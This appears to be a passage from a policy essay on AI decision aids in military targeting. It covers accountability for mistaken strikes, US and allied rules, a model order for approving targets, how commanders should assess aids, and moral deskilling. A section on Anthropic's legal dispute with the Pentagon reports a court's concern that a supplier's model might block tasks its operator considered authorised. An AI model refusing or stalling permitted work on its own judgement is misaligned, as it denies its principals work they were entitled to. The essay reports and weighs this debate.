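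In October 2015, an American aircraft attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 service members, including a general, but brought no criminal charges. It said that none of them had known the building was a hospital. An aid can make this defence easier, because a person who approved an attack can cite a label with a high confidence score as evidence that her mistake was sincere.

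### States and suppliers

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even if no individual is guilty of a crime. The Hague Convention of 1907, which binds the United States, requires a state that violates the laws of war to pay compensation where appropriate, and makes the state responsible for all acts by members of its forces. State responsibility can therefore fill part of the gap that criminal law leaves. But lawyers disagree about whether an attack that results from a reasonable mistake breaks the law.

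Victims also have trouble finding a court that can hear their claims. The International Court of Justice decides only cases between states that have accepted its jurisdiction. It ruled in 2012 that Italian courts could not hear claims against Germany for what German forces did in the Second World War, because states have immunity for such acts. That immunity is an obstacle to the proceedings over Minab that Iran says it has begun in four European countries. The International Criminal Court could not try individuals for the strike unless Iran accepted its jurisdiction or the UN Security Council referred the case. In Gaza the court has jurisdiction, even over nationals of states that never joined it, because Palestine became a member in 2015.

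Suppliers are even harder to hold liable in the United States. Relatives of people killed on Iran Air 655 sued the government and companies that helped build Aegis. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the case. It held that US forces owe no duty of reasonable care to the people they attack in combat, and that letting the relatives sue the manufacturers would create such a duty indirectly.

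In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a military contractor isn't liable for a faulty design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government about any dangers that only the contractor knew of. It is unclear how well this rule fits software that the supplier keeps updating, since the government may never have approved precise specifications for the version in use. The warning requirement at least gives suppliers a reason to disclose known flaws.

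The Lemkin Institute, a campaign group, says that humanitarian law also binds businesses and managers whose activities are closely linked to an armed conflict. A manager who knowingly helps others commit a war crime can be guilty. This knowledge will be hard to prove if the armed force keeps its operations secret from the company. The International Criminal Court also has no power to try companies.

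Suppliers also have limited control over how armed forces use their products. According to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), the US government now requires AI companies to accept "any lawful use", a condition that OpenAI agreed to after Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. A company that has signed such terms can't forbid a particular lawful operation, and it would be unfair to blame it as if it could. The company still decides what its software checks and what to tell users about those checks. Palantir may be right that the government was responsible for the outdated record of the Minab school. But if the company knew that officers expected Maven to catch such records, it had a moral duty to tell them that Maven didn't, whatever the contract said.

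## Moral guidance before an aid is used

Moral guidance is the set of instructions that superiors give staff before anyone uses an aid. It covers what staff may use the aid for, how they should weigh its errors, which decisions people must make themselves and who is responsible for the result. Whether a person who approves a wrong strike deserves blame depends partly on what her superiors told her to check.

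US military doctrine acknowledges that such guidance is needed. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved but did not publish a new edition of its manual on how US forces choose what to attack. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, the manual foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also says AI-enhanced decisions pose serious moral and legal dilemmas that require "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but it doesn't supply any. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Even if that is true, the human still needs guidance on what to do.

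### US rules and how far they reach aids

The best-known US policy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), an internal order that binds the department's staff. Designers must allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the people who authorise a weapon's use must do so with "appropriate care" and obey the law of war and their rules of engagement. The US government has explained that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible because the right level of judgement differs between weapons and situations. An approver therefore can't learn from the directive how much judgement the warehouse decision requires.

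The directive also covers only weapon systems. A guided missile that flies to a building an officer has selected counts as a semi-autonomous weapon, but the software that put the building on her list usually doesn't count as a weapon. The directive requires new tests if a software change alters how an autonomous weapon operates, but it would not by itself have required any when the Pentagon replaced Claude with other models in Maven.

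CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software that leads to a strike as a weapon system. That would close the gap, but Maven also handles logistics and budgets, which don't need a weapons review. It would be more practical to apply the rules to any function that nominates, ranks or describes targets, whatever else the software does. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* also prefers tightening the directive's definitions to replacing them.

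On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the defence secretary 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. The deadline fell on September 3, and no revised text appears to be public. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth in June with concerns about a hurried rewrite. He warned that significantly reducing the safeguards would risk "friendly fire and civilian harm", as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

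NSPM-11 applies to decision aids because it covers all AI in national security. It requires systems to be reliable and controllable, and it makes commanders accountable. The obligations in its accountability section, however, concern free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and the civil liberties of Americans. The memorandum mentions minimising harm to civilians as a benefit of AI but adds no duty toward people who live near a target.

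It also revoked President Biden's 2024 memorandum on the same subject, along with "associated guidance". That guidance seems to include a framework that was more specific than most official rules on decision aids. The framework had barred agencies from using AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike unless they had rigorously tested the system and made trained staff responsible for the estimates.

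Hegseth's AI strategy of January 9, 2026 is an internal order too. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) quotes two of its lines, "speed wins" and the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The second line compares how bad two errors would be, much as a commander does when she chooses a threshold. But it is about how fast the department adopts AI, and an officer who applied it to the warehouse would be misreading it. She might do so anyway if she had no separate instruction about targets.

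Congress has passed some binding rules. The defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to develop a standard way of assessing its AI models by June 2027 and to finish assessing its major systems, those with at least 500 users a year, by January 2028. Maven should qualify. The assessments must cover testing and compliance with ethical principles, but Basumallik and colleagues point out that Congress set no minimum performance level. They also worry that some of the most powerful systems may have fewer than 500 users.

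The most detailed US text is a draft framework that the Senate Armed Services Committee endorsed in June, described in Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Under the draft, "human judgment" requires that a system have human supervision, a way to intervene or stop it, manual control if something fails, and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. The Pentagon would also have to keep a store of failures and near misses. The targeting records would help an inquiry, and the store of failures could help a unit learn where an aid goes wrong. The draft would also require the Pentagon's testing office to check that systems work in realistic conditions, but the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds. Congress had not yet passed the bill by November 17, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The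 National Security Outlook* (2026).

### Allied and international texts

Other governments' texts often cover decision aids more clearly than Directive 3000.09, but they contain just as little guidance on how to approve a target. The British and NATO wording below comes from The Cove. The REAIM summits on responsible AI in the military domain began in The Hague in 2023.

| Text | Binding force | Main demands | What it leaves open |
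|---|---|---|---|
| UK, JSP 936 (2024) | Mandatory policy within the Ministry of Defence, not law | "Appropriate human oversight"; senior officers responsible for AI | How much oversight a particular strike needs |
| NATO, Principles of Responsible Use (2021, revised 2024) | Political commitment by member states | "Appropriate levels of judgment and care"; clear human responsibility | Which person is responsible, and what counts as care |
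| Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy (2023) | Not legally binding; more than 50 states have endorsed it | Testing for well-defined uses; senior oversight of high-consequence uses; training against automation bias | How well an aid must perform, and what an approver must check |
| UN General Assembly resolution 79/239 (2024) | Not legally binding | International law applies at every stage of a military AI system's life | How the law applies to a particular recommendation |
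| REAIM, *Blueprint for Action*, Seoul (2024) | Not legally binding | Appropriate human involvement; people stay responsible | How much involvement is appropriate |
| REAIM, *Pathways to Action*, A Coruña (2026) | Not legally binding | Human responsibility; clear chains of command; risk assessment and testing | How much risk is acceptable, and who decides |

Support for the REAIM texts has shrunk. About 60 states, including the United States, endorsed the Seoul text. In February 2026, only 35 of the 85 states present in A Coruña endorsed the new text, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

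The UN General Assembly followed its 2024 resolution with a call for informal talks on military AI in Geneva in 2026. In the older UN talks on autonomous weapons, 42 states called for "meaningful human control" in September 2025. Agreement on that phrase would not help the warehouse approver, who already has control on paper.

Diplomats have good reasons for vague wording. Dozens of states can agree on "appropriate", and a general principle will not go out of date when a supplier releases a new model. But vague wording causes problems if nobody at a lower level turns the principle into instructions. The British policy comes closest to requiring this, because it makes particular officers responsible for ensuring that AI projects assess their ethical risks. That assessment, however, can take place years before anyone uses an aid to find rockets in a particular town.

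### What rigorous guidance would settle

A commander should first decide which uses of the aid to permit. She might let her staff use it to detect vehicles in open country, where they have tested it, but not to infer from a man's phone contacts that he belongs to an armed group. Approving a whole product such as Maven would be too broad, because one function may be reliable and another nearly useless.

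She also has to decide how bad each kind of error is. By the threshold rule derived earlier, if she considers a wrong strike 19 times as bad as a missed target, her staff should be at least 95 percent sure before they strike. The ratio may differ between a town and an empty stretch of sea. Officers may find it distasteful to put a number on this, but if she writes the ratio down, her superiors, lawyers and perhaps the public can object to it.

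Guidance on checks should specify how recent the information must be, which sources to use and who should be involved. An analyst told to "verify the target" could look up the same old database entry again, which an instruction to "get an image less than 48 hours old" would rule out.

Some decisions should be left to people, including whether the expected civilian harm is excessive and whether to change the limits themselves. Staff in Gaza reportedly lowered Lavender's threshold on days when it produced too few names. Guidance could have allowed only one named officer to lower it and ruled out a shortage of targets as a reason.

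The guidance should also set a condition for stopping use of the aid. Suppose tests show that 5 percent of an aid's nominations are wrong. Analysts who check nominations in batches of 50 should then expect two or three errors per batch. If the rule is to stop at six errors, an aid that still works as tested will trigger it by chance in about 4 percent of batches, assuming independent errors. An aid whose error rate has risen to 20 percent will trigger it in about 95 percent of batches. The rule works only if the analysts' checks are good enough to find the errors.

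Finally, guidance should specify who is responsible for what. One officer might answer for the threshold, another for the age of the records and a third for having enough people to check them. The Pentagon has written similar rules to get anti-drone equipment to units faster, in a memorandum Hegseth signed on September 28. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, every approval hurdle must have a responsible owner and a deadline, and anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. A rule for target approval could instead require a signed explanation from anyone who approves a strike without the usual checks.

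### An order an approver could follow

A commander could turn the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" into the following order about buildings that software has nominated as targets. The colonel and the numbers are invented, and another commander might reasonably choose different numbers.

1. Use the software to find and rank buildings. Do not count its label or score as evidence of what a building is.
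2. Before you approve a strike, get an image less than 48 hours old. Have an analyst who has not seen the score list the civilian uses the building could have, with the evidence against each.
3. Get a second source that does not depend on the same record or sensor.
4. Find out who is likely to be inside and next door at the hour of the strike. If nobody knows, do not enter zero.
5. We would rather lose 19 real targets than destroy one building by mistake. Refuse unless you are at least 95 percent sure.
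6. Decide for yourself whether the expected civilian deaths are excessive, and write down why in your own words.
7. If you cannot finish these checks, wait or refuse. Nobody will ask you to justify a refusal. You may skip step 2 or 3 only if someone is firing from the building now, and you must record which step you skipped.
8. Stop using the software for buildings if analysts reject six nominations in a batch of 50, or if the supplier changes the model. Only Colonel Hart may restart it.
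9. Colonel Hart answers for having enough analysts to carry out this order.

The analyst in step 2 works without the score because people seem to resist wrong advice better once they have formed their own view, as the cadets at West Point did. A weakness of step 5 is that an officer who says she is 95 percent sure may be right much less often. The unit could compare these confidence estimates with what it later learns about the buildings.

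Suppose the truck with the tubes is at the warehouse and the staff expect it to leave in 20 minutes. Rockets hit the town yesterday. The newest image is five days old, and the nearest drone is 40 minutes away. The approver is 80 percent sure the truck is a launcher, and two people probably live next door. Nobody is firing from the warehouse, so the exception in step 7 doesn't apply, and the approver has to let the truck go.

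Suppose also that a launcher that escaped would kill two people in the town, on average, before anyone found it again. Letting the truck go then costs

0.8 × 2 = 1.6 expected deaths,

while a strike would kill the two neighbours whether or not the tubes are rockets. The order gives the less deadly answer, even without counting anyone in the warehouse. But if the launcher would kill five people, letting it go costs 0.8 × 5 = 4 expected deaths, twice as many as the strike. Many people think it is worse to kill the neighbours than to fail to save the same number of townspeople, but it is much less clear that this outweighs a difference of two lives.

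The order fails in this version of the case because it applies the same ratio to every building, whether it holds a launcher that will probably fire tonight or is a depot that can wait. The commander could set a lower threshold for weapons that are likely to fire within hours. This would help the town, but staff could describe a great many targets in a war that way. Such forecasts can also be sincere and wrong, as when Captain Rogers of the Vincennes believed that a fighter was about to attack his ship.

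Another solution is to keep the narrow exception and let one senior officer waive a step by phone, with her name in the record. This takes minutes and makes her accountable for the choice, but it works only if she sometimes refuses. When US commanders needed the defence secretary's approval for the deadliest strikes in Iraq in 2003, he reportedly granted every request.

The Minab school would have been an easier case. It had stood there for years and nobody was firing from it, so no exception would have applied. An analyst who had a recent image and had to list the building's civilian uses would probably have noticed the football pitch and the painted walls. If the command had had enough people to comply with the order, it would probably have prevented that strike.

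### The inspector general's review

US policy on civilian harm shows what can happen to guidance when there are too few people to carry it out. The Pentagon adopted an action plan in 2022 and turned it into a standing instruction in December 2023. The two documents provided for specialists at the commands, a centre of expertise and better data about the harm that US operations cause. These measures were much more concrete than a principle about appropriate judgement.

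The inspector general reported in May 2026 that the department had since lost or reassigned such staff and stopped paying for the data platform. Central Command's team was cut from ten people to one. If a specialist needs an hour to review each target, ten people can review a list of 1,000 in two and a half working weeks, while one person needs 25 weeks.

The targeting manual the Pentagon approved in April contains new material on reducing civilian harm, which a Joint Staff spokesperson described to Bloomberg as one of its "key updates". But officers can't carry out this improved guidance if the people who were supposed to apply it have gone.

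The inspector general's findings suggest that guidance needs a condition that takes effect when resources disappear, though they are not evidence that the policy itself was bad or that the cuts caused a particular death. An order could allow staff to use a targeting aid only while a set number of reviewers is on duty. A leader who cut the reviewers would then also lose the aid's speed, and so would have a reason to keep them.

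### Whether more guidance is needed

Officials who think existing law is enough can point out that it already binds every officer, whatever software she uses. Treaties, case law and trained lawyers also support it, while extra moral rules would reflect the opinions of whoever wrote them. The Pentagon's demand that suppliers accept "any lawful use" rests on the similar idea that legality should be the only limit on how its forces use a product.

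But law leaves many choices open. Two officers may disagree about how many civilian deaths the rockets justify, and a court might find both reasonable. Armed forces also have rules of engagement, which often forbid attacks that the law would permit. A defender of existing law can fairly answer that these rules are already a form of moral guidance, and that commanders need to extend them to software rather than invent a new code of ethics. If so, the two sides disagree about little, since rules of engagement could include an order like the one above.

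Guidance that goes beyond the law raises different problems. Officers may start to follow the list instead of looking at the building, and no list covers every case, as the escaping truck shows. Greater precision can also hide how arbitrary a number is, since there is no moral reason to choose 19 over 15. The best answer is that a debatable number is easier to correct than an unstated one, and that the order still leaves a person to judge whether the harm is excessive.

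Others object that guidance slows a force down and gives a less scrupulous enemy an advantage. NSPM-11 describes America's competitors as using military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". *Speed Over Caution* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) interprets the memorandum as a decisive shift in priority from cautious governance to rapid adoption. Speed can protect civilians as well as soldiers, because a launcher that survives until evening may be used to kill people in the town.

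How much checking slows an attack depends on which targets need it. If 300 of 1,000 targets are buildings near civilians and each of those needs a 30-minute check, the checks take 150 hours of work, or one eight-hour shift for 19 people. Settling the rules in advance can also save time, because nobody has to argue during the attack about what counts as verification. A mistaken strike isn't useful, even against an enemy without scruples. The missiles that hit the school in Minab did nothing to weaken the naval base next door. Still, some checks will let real targets escape, and a commander who adopts them should admit that this may harm her own side.

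Other critics think the guidance is too weak. EPIC, a privacy group, says in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum pays "lip service" to constitutional rights and civil liberties. More generally, critics worry that vague principles make a practice look responsible without changing it. A ban on a particular use is easier to understand, and an officer under pressure can cite it without having to win an argument about what is appropriate.

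The Senate draft's one ban would forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed also banning AI from the targeting of nuclear weapons, a ban that would cover decision aids, but Liang notes that the committee left this out.

Bans also have drawbacks. If staff may not use software to infer who belongs to an armed group, they may go back to rumours and informants, which can be worse. A ban on software is also hard to verify from outside, and the states that use the software most may not sign. These objections are weaker when an aid is wrong about most of the people it flags and a proper check takes as long as the original investigation. In such uses the armed force gains little unless it skips the check, so a ban would deprive it of few benefits that it could defend. In the nuclear case, an error could do so much harm that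 hardly any amount of time saved would justify the risk.

### Who may set the limits

In a 2026 dispute, Anthropic tried to limit how the Pentagon could use the AI models it supplied. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended two exceptions to "all lawful uses", arguing that the best current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that mass surveillance of Americans was incompatible with democratic values. The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in either use, but would not let a company dictate how it made operational decisions.

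After the talks failed, Hegseth announced that he was labelling Anthropic a supply chain risk, and he issued the formal determination four days later, on March 3. Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found in August that the government had wanted to "make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising it, and had no real basis for believing that the company would sabotage its model. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her ruling, which still stands.

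The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on the other designation, ruling 2–1 for the Pentagon on September 25, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority found that the department could reasonably fear Anthropic would design Claude to block tasks the department considered authorised. It saw no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that a supply chain risk depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not a supply chain risk under the law.

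Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell wrote that the ruling "completely validates the Department's position". Anthropic said it respectfully disagreed and pointed to the other court's decision. On October 13 it asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors.

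Seventeen former national security officials supported Anthropic's request for a rehearing, arguing that no company can promise to develop its products safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes may lead to a designation (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). A think tank aligned with Trump backed the Pentagon, citing Anthropic's own statements about the dangers of frontier AI (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). On November 18 the government asked the court to deny the request, saying the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending two days later, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that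 the full court would probably hear it.

The Pentagon has a strong argument about authority. Voters can remove a government, and Congress can question its officials, but neither can dismiss a company's chief executive. A commander also can't accept a supplier's safeguard stopping her software during an operation her government has approved. If each supplier imposed its own rules, her staff might not know which tasks the software would perform on a given day.

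Anthropic's argument doesn't require a company to command anyone, because a supplier can refuse to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe. The supplier may know better than its customer where a model fails, and the customer can buy from somebody else, as the Pentagon did. If the supplier states its limits before the contract is signed, the customer can plan around them. These points support a supplier's right to decline more strongly than a right to build in restrictions that the customer hasn't agreed to. The courts are deciding the narrower question of whether the government may exclude a company in this way after it declines.

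The White House has sided with the Pentagon in its policy. NSPM-11 orders agencies to ensure that no company can block the use of an AI system that US forces depend on. Limits on lawful uses would then have to come from Congress, the executive or commanders themselves. Even if Anthropic won completely, little would change for the warehouse approver, because neither of the company's two limits covers aids like the one she uses.

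## Preparing leaders to assess an aid

The fictional Colonel Hart's order limits how her staff may use an aid. Before giving that order, she has to decide whether they should use the aid at all, probably while a supplier, a superior and some of her own officers are urging her to approve it. She can't inspect the software herself, but she can ask for evidence about it.

### Six questions for a commander

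| Question | Why she needs the answer |
|---|---|
| What did the developers test it on? | The aid may fail in places, seasons or conditions that the test left out, and a test of an old version may not apply to the new one |
| How does it fail? | Staff can look out for a mistake they know about, and the enemy may try to cause it |
| How often is a flagged case wrong here? | The supplier's accuracy figure comes from other data, with a different base rate |
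| How old are the data? | A building may have changed hands since the last record |
| Can staff check its output independently? | A check that relies on the aid's own data will tend to repeat its mistakes |
| Can an inquiry reconstruct the decision later? | Without records, nobody can find the cause of a wrong strike or establish who knew what |

When she asks how the aid fails, she should also ask how an enemy could fool it. Huitt (2025), in *Leadership*, describes research from 2017 on images altered in ways that people don't notice. An image classifier hosted by Amazon mislabelled 96 percent of them, and one hosted by Google mislabelled 89 percent. Those classifiers are long out of date, and an enemy who can't edit a drone's video would have to get the same effect with paint or netting, which is harder. But a test on images nobody has tampered with can't show how well the aid will work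 against someone who is trying to fool it.

In *Trust in AI*, a paper for the British defence think tank RUSI, Balis and O'Neill (2022) cover some of the same ground with five "trust points": the purpose for which a force uses AI, the data, the way the system processes them, the output, and the organisation around the system. They call the points multiplicative, so if trust in one is zero, overall trust is zero. They give no units, so this is more a figure of speech than a formula. It is still good advice, because a well-tested classifier doesn't make up for a worthless database. However, officers can trust an aid on all five points and still be wrong about it.

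### Assessing an invented aid

Suppose a supplier offers Colonel Hart an aid that marks buildings where a militia probably keeps rockets. It uses drone images and the locations of suspected militia members' phones. The supplier says the aid is 94 percent accurate.

The developers tested the aid on 1,200 buildings in a dry region in summer, but the colonel's district is in the hills and it is now winter. The version they tested is also two updates old. She can therefore learn little from the 94 percent figure, although these differences don't prove that the aid will fail. The supplier admits that the aid sometimes mistakes long pipes for rockets. The drone images are from yesterday, but the register that the software uses to identify houses, schools and clinics is four years old. The software keeps each flag and its score for 30 days, but not the images or the version number, which an inquiry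 would need.

She can work around these problems. Her staff can check recent images instead of relying on the register, save the missing records themselves and ask for a test of the current version. She may decide that the aid isn't worth so much trouble, but she doesn't have to reject it yet.

The answer about wrong flags sounds much better. Last month her staff checked 40 buildings that the aid had flagged in this district and confirmed 34 of them, or 85 percent. When she asks how, an analyst explains that they looked up the phone records and counted a flag as correct if militia members' phones had been in the building. But the aid had used the same phone locations to flag the buildings. A restaurant where militiamen eat lunch could pass this check. The 85 percent shows only that the aid's flags usually match the data it used to make them, and nobody knows how often the flags are wrong.

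Given this answer, she should not use the aid to nominate targets. If she does, her list will fill up with buildings that look confirmed, and the label "two sources" will mislead an approver who sees it.

The stop doesn't have to be permanent. The colonel could have analysts who haven't seen the phone data examine the same 40 buildings, using new images and reports from people nearby. Suppose they conclude that 14 hold rockets and 26 don't. Because the sample is small, the true share of wrong flags could plausibly be from about 50 to 78 percent. She could still use the aid to decide where to send the next drone, but not as a reason to strike.

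Sometimes a leader who asks how an aid performed in testing will get no answer, because the results are secret or nobody kept them. Wood and Rebera (2026) argue in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that people ought not to use a system without a minimal understanding of how it works, what mistakes it might make and how serious those mistakes are. By that standard, the lack of an answer is a reason against using the aid.

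Getting the answers takes days, so she has to ask before an operation, not when a truck is about to leave. She also has to ask again after every important update. Balis and O'Neill suggest "continuing trustworthiness" for AI, modelled on the continuing airworthiness that air forces require of their aircraft.

### How much technical knowledge a commander needs

Some instructors want officers to learn how the software works internally. Lieutenant Colonel Timothy Williams, who teaches a new course at the US Army's Command and General Staff College, says that "AI is just another weapon system" (Hauck, 2026, *New Army Command and General Staff College course creates AI sharpshooters*). Soldiers learn to take their rifles apart so that they know what to do when one malfunctions, and Williams wants his students to know in similar detail how developers build and train AI.

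The comparison with a rifle has limits. A soldier can tell when a rifle has jammed and can usually find the cause by taking it apart. But a classifier's wrong label looks just like a right one, and nobody can find the cause by reading through the millions of numbers in the classifier. Wood and Rebera distinguish two kinds of opacity. A system is opaque in practice if a competent person could understand it but there is too much to go through, or a new version arrives before they finish. It is opaque in principle if nobody, including its developers, can understand it.

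General knowledge of machine learning helps. An officer who knows that a classifier learns from examples will think to ask which examples it learned from. But when Colonel Hart asked her staff how they knew, she learned that they had checked the aid against its own data, which she couldn't have worked out from general knowledge alone.

Balis and O'Neill think basic competence is enough if commanders have specialists to advise them. Commanders "do not need to become experts in the technology", but they should appreciate its limits and be able to work with people who know more. They should also understand probabilities and confidence levels, which may be the harder requirement. Balis and O'Neill cite anecdotal evidence that the British Army often steers its numerate officers towards areas such as procurement, and that the majors it picks for staff college are frequently in the bottom quarter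 for numeracy. If so, those majors might benefit more from a week of statistics than a week of programming.

However, specialists have to be available. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) describes a shortage of suitably qualified and experienced people as the most significant challenge in using AI responsibly. It reports that all the ministry's organisations identified this challenge. The specialist who knows an aid best may also be employed by the company that sells it.

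Balis and O'Neill tell a story about the French Army that shows what a commander might want from such a person. When machines began to pack the army's parachutes, the parachute regiments lost confidence in them. The army restored it by making the machine's supervisor, who thereby took a risk that few suppliers of targeting software match, jump with a randomly chosen parachute that the machine had packed.

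People who know the work can be as useful as people who know the software. The telecoms company BT used an AI decision aid when it replaced Britain's telephone network. A BT researcher told Balis and O'Neill that the project went best when the longest-serving engineers worked alongside the AI experts. In a headquarters, an analyst who has studied the district for years may spot at once that a building the aid has flagged is a restaurant.

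Du Parcq (2025) argues in *Leading with integrity in defence AI* that personal skills matter too. She wants leaders who listen, ask the right questions and notice what people leave unsaid. She heads consulting at a leadership institute, so she has a stake in this conclusion, but the colonel's follow-up question about the 34 buildings is a good example of what she means.

The two sides of this dispute disagree less than they seem to, since neither expects every commander to build a classifier. Every commander who relies on an aid should be able to ask the six questions and recognise a bad answer, which requires some knowledge of statistics. Someone on her staff should also be able to test the software and report a fault without going through the supplier. It is much less clear that she needs to know how to program.

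### Relying on software that nobody can inspect

It is sometimes reasonable to rely on something you can't inspect. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone could explain how it relieves pain, because they could see that it did. A record of correct results could justify relying on an opaque aid in the same way, provided that people can find out which results were correct and the supplier doesn't keep changing the product.

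Wood and Rebera start from the stricter position that, all else being equal, a commander should not use an opaque system if a person or a program with predictable rules could do the job. To explain when she should make an exception, they treat judgement as a limited resource that tiredness, stress and too many decisions use up. They imagine a commander watching an enemy mobilise. She can cope for now, but she expects that a second front or sabotage behind her lines would overwhelm her. If she has no other help, she may let opaque software do some of the intelligence analysis or launch interceptors at incoming missiles, so that she has enough judgement left for the decisions that need it most.

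They also propose a test for the end of the day or the mission. A commander who has handed tasks to an opaque system should by then have nearly exhausted her judgement, and if she hasn't, she delegated too much.

This test could be dangerous for two reasons. First, a commander who plans to finish the day with no judgement left has no reserve for a surprise attack at midnight. Second, exhausted people are bad at noticing how exhausted they are, and she would be handing work to the software when she was least able to check it. Wood and Rebera partly answer the second objection by making superiors responsible for taking the decision away from officers who can't make it well.

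The idea of a store of judgement is also more an analogy than a finding. Lack of sleep does harm decisions, but psychologists have had trouble confirming a related theory, that using self-control drains a limited supply of it. In 2016, 23 laboratories repeated a standard test of that theory with more than 2,000 people and found an effect close to zero.

The rule against opaque systems could lead to deaths if an opaque aid makes fewer mistakes than the staff do. Wood and Rebera allow for this by accepting opaque systems that clearly improve outcomes. But they also accept ones that streamline processes or reduce the inputs needed for a result, and almost any supplier could claim one of those benefits. Colonel Hart would do better to accept only opaque systems that clearly improve outcomes, and to ask for evidence of this from her own district.

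They also suggest that operators learn the small signs that a system is near the limit of what it can do, as a handler does with an animal. Experienced users may well develop such a feel for an aid. However, a handler soon finds out whether her dog was right about a suitcase, while a targeting staff may never learn what was in a building. An aid, unlike a dog, can also change suddenly with an update. The staff could therefore be confident in their feel for the aid and be wrong.

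Users also need evidence to exercise good judgement. In one of Wood and Rebera's examples, software flags an unarmed man as a threat, and a user who watches the video sees that he has no weapon. She would see nothing comparable by looking at a closed warehouse or a list of phones.

### Moral deskilling

Moral deskilling is the loss of moral judgement through lack of practice. The philosopher Shannon Vallor has written about it since 2013. Ringquist and Thompson apply the idea to decision aids in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases* (2026). Both teach at the Army's staff college and do not oppose using AI.

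Ringquist and Thompson take their argument from Aristotle, who held that people become just by doing just acts. In the same way, an officer acquires practical wisdom by deliberating about particular cases. If an aid gives her a recommendation, she can skip the deliberation, and if she does this often enough, deferring becomes a habit that shapes her character as much as judging would have. This could happen even if the aid is accurate and each decision is better than the one she would have made alone. The damage would show up later, when the aid was wrong or unavailable. They add that the temptation to defer is a form of what Aristotle called *akrasia*, or weakness of will, but they also say that an officer who routinely ignores useful tools may lack prudence.

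Philosophers have long discussed the case of a soldier who has an enemy in his sights but hesitates because the man is bathing or enjoying the sunshine. Wood and Rebera use such cases to show that a targeting system may correctly identify a combatant but miss the reasons to wonder whether anyone should kill him. An officer who sees only the label "combatant" never gets the chance to hesitate. Hesitating doesn't mean she ought to hold fire, but she won't get better at judging whether she should if she never faces the question.

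There is some evidence that people lose technical skills when they rely on automation. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish medical centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found one kind of growth in 28 percent of patients before the introduction and in 22 percent afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so something else may also have changed.

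Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator in 2014. Their manual control had mostly survived years of automated flying, but they had more trouble with thinking tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. If officers are similar, they may still know the routines of targeting but lose some of the thinking skills that targeting requires.

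But finding growths and tracking an aircraft are not moral skills, so the claim that moral judgement fades in the same way is only an analogy. Ringquist and Thompson offer no measurements, and they decline to say whether Israeli officers in Gaza lost any moral skill.

Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, make a similar argument based on the work of the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz. They think that *coup d'œil*, his term for a commander's ability to grasp a confused situation quickly, needs practice and that reliance on AI erodes it. They also worry that commanders who use the same models will miss the same surprises. In support, they cite research in which people in high-stakes settings accepted wrong automated recommendations 60 to 80 percent of the time. This can't be a general rate, because the West Point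 cadets followed wrong advice only about 8 percent of the time. It also wouldn't establish deskilling, which is a decline over months or years, because people might defer just as often on their first day with an aid.

If people become what they repeatedly do, as Aristotle argued, an officer who spends years approving careless strikes without any software is also practising carelessness. Practice improves judgement only if somebody points out the mistakes. An aid could even improve moral judgement if it counted the trucks and left officers more time to think about a family living nearby. But the armed force would have to let them keep that time instead of using it to get through more targets.

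Wood and Rebera respond to the worry about deskilling by arguing that a commander who follows their rule will use aids only when she has to, and so will keep making most decisions herself. But they admit that if one task is always the first to be handed to the software, officers will lose the skill for it, and they know of no sure way to prevent this.

### Practice without aids

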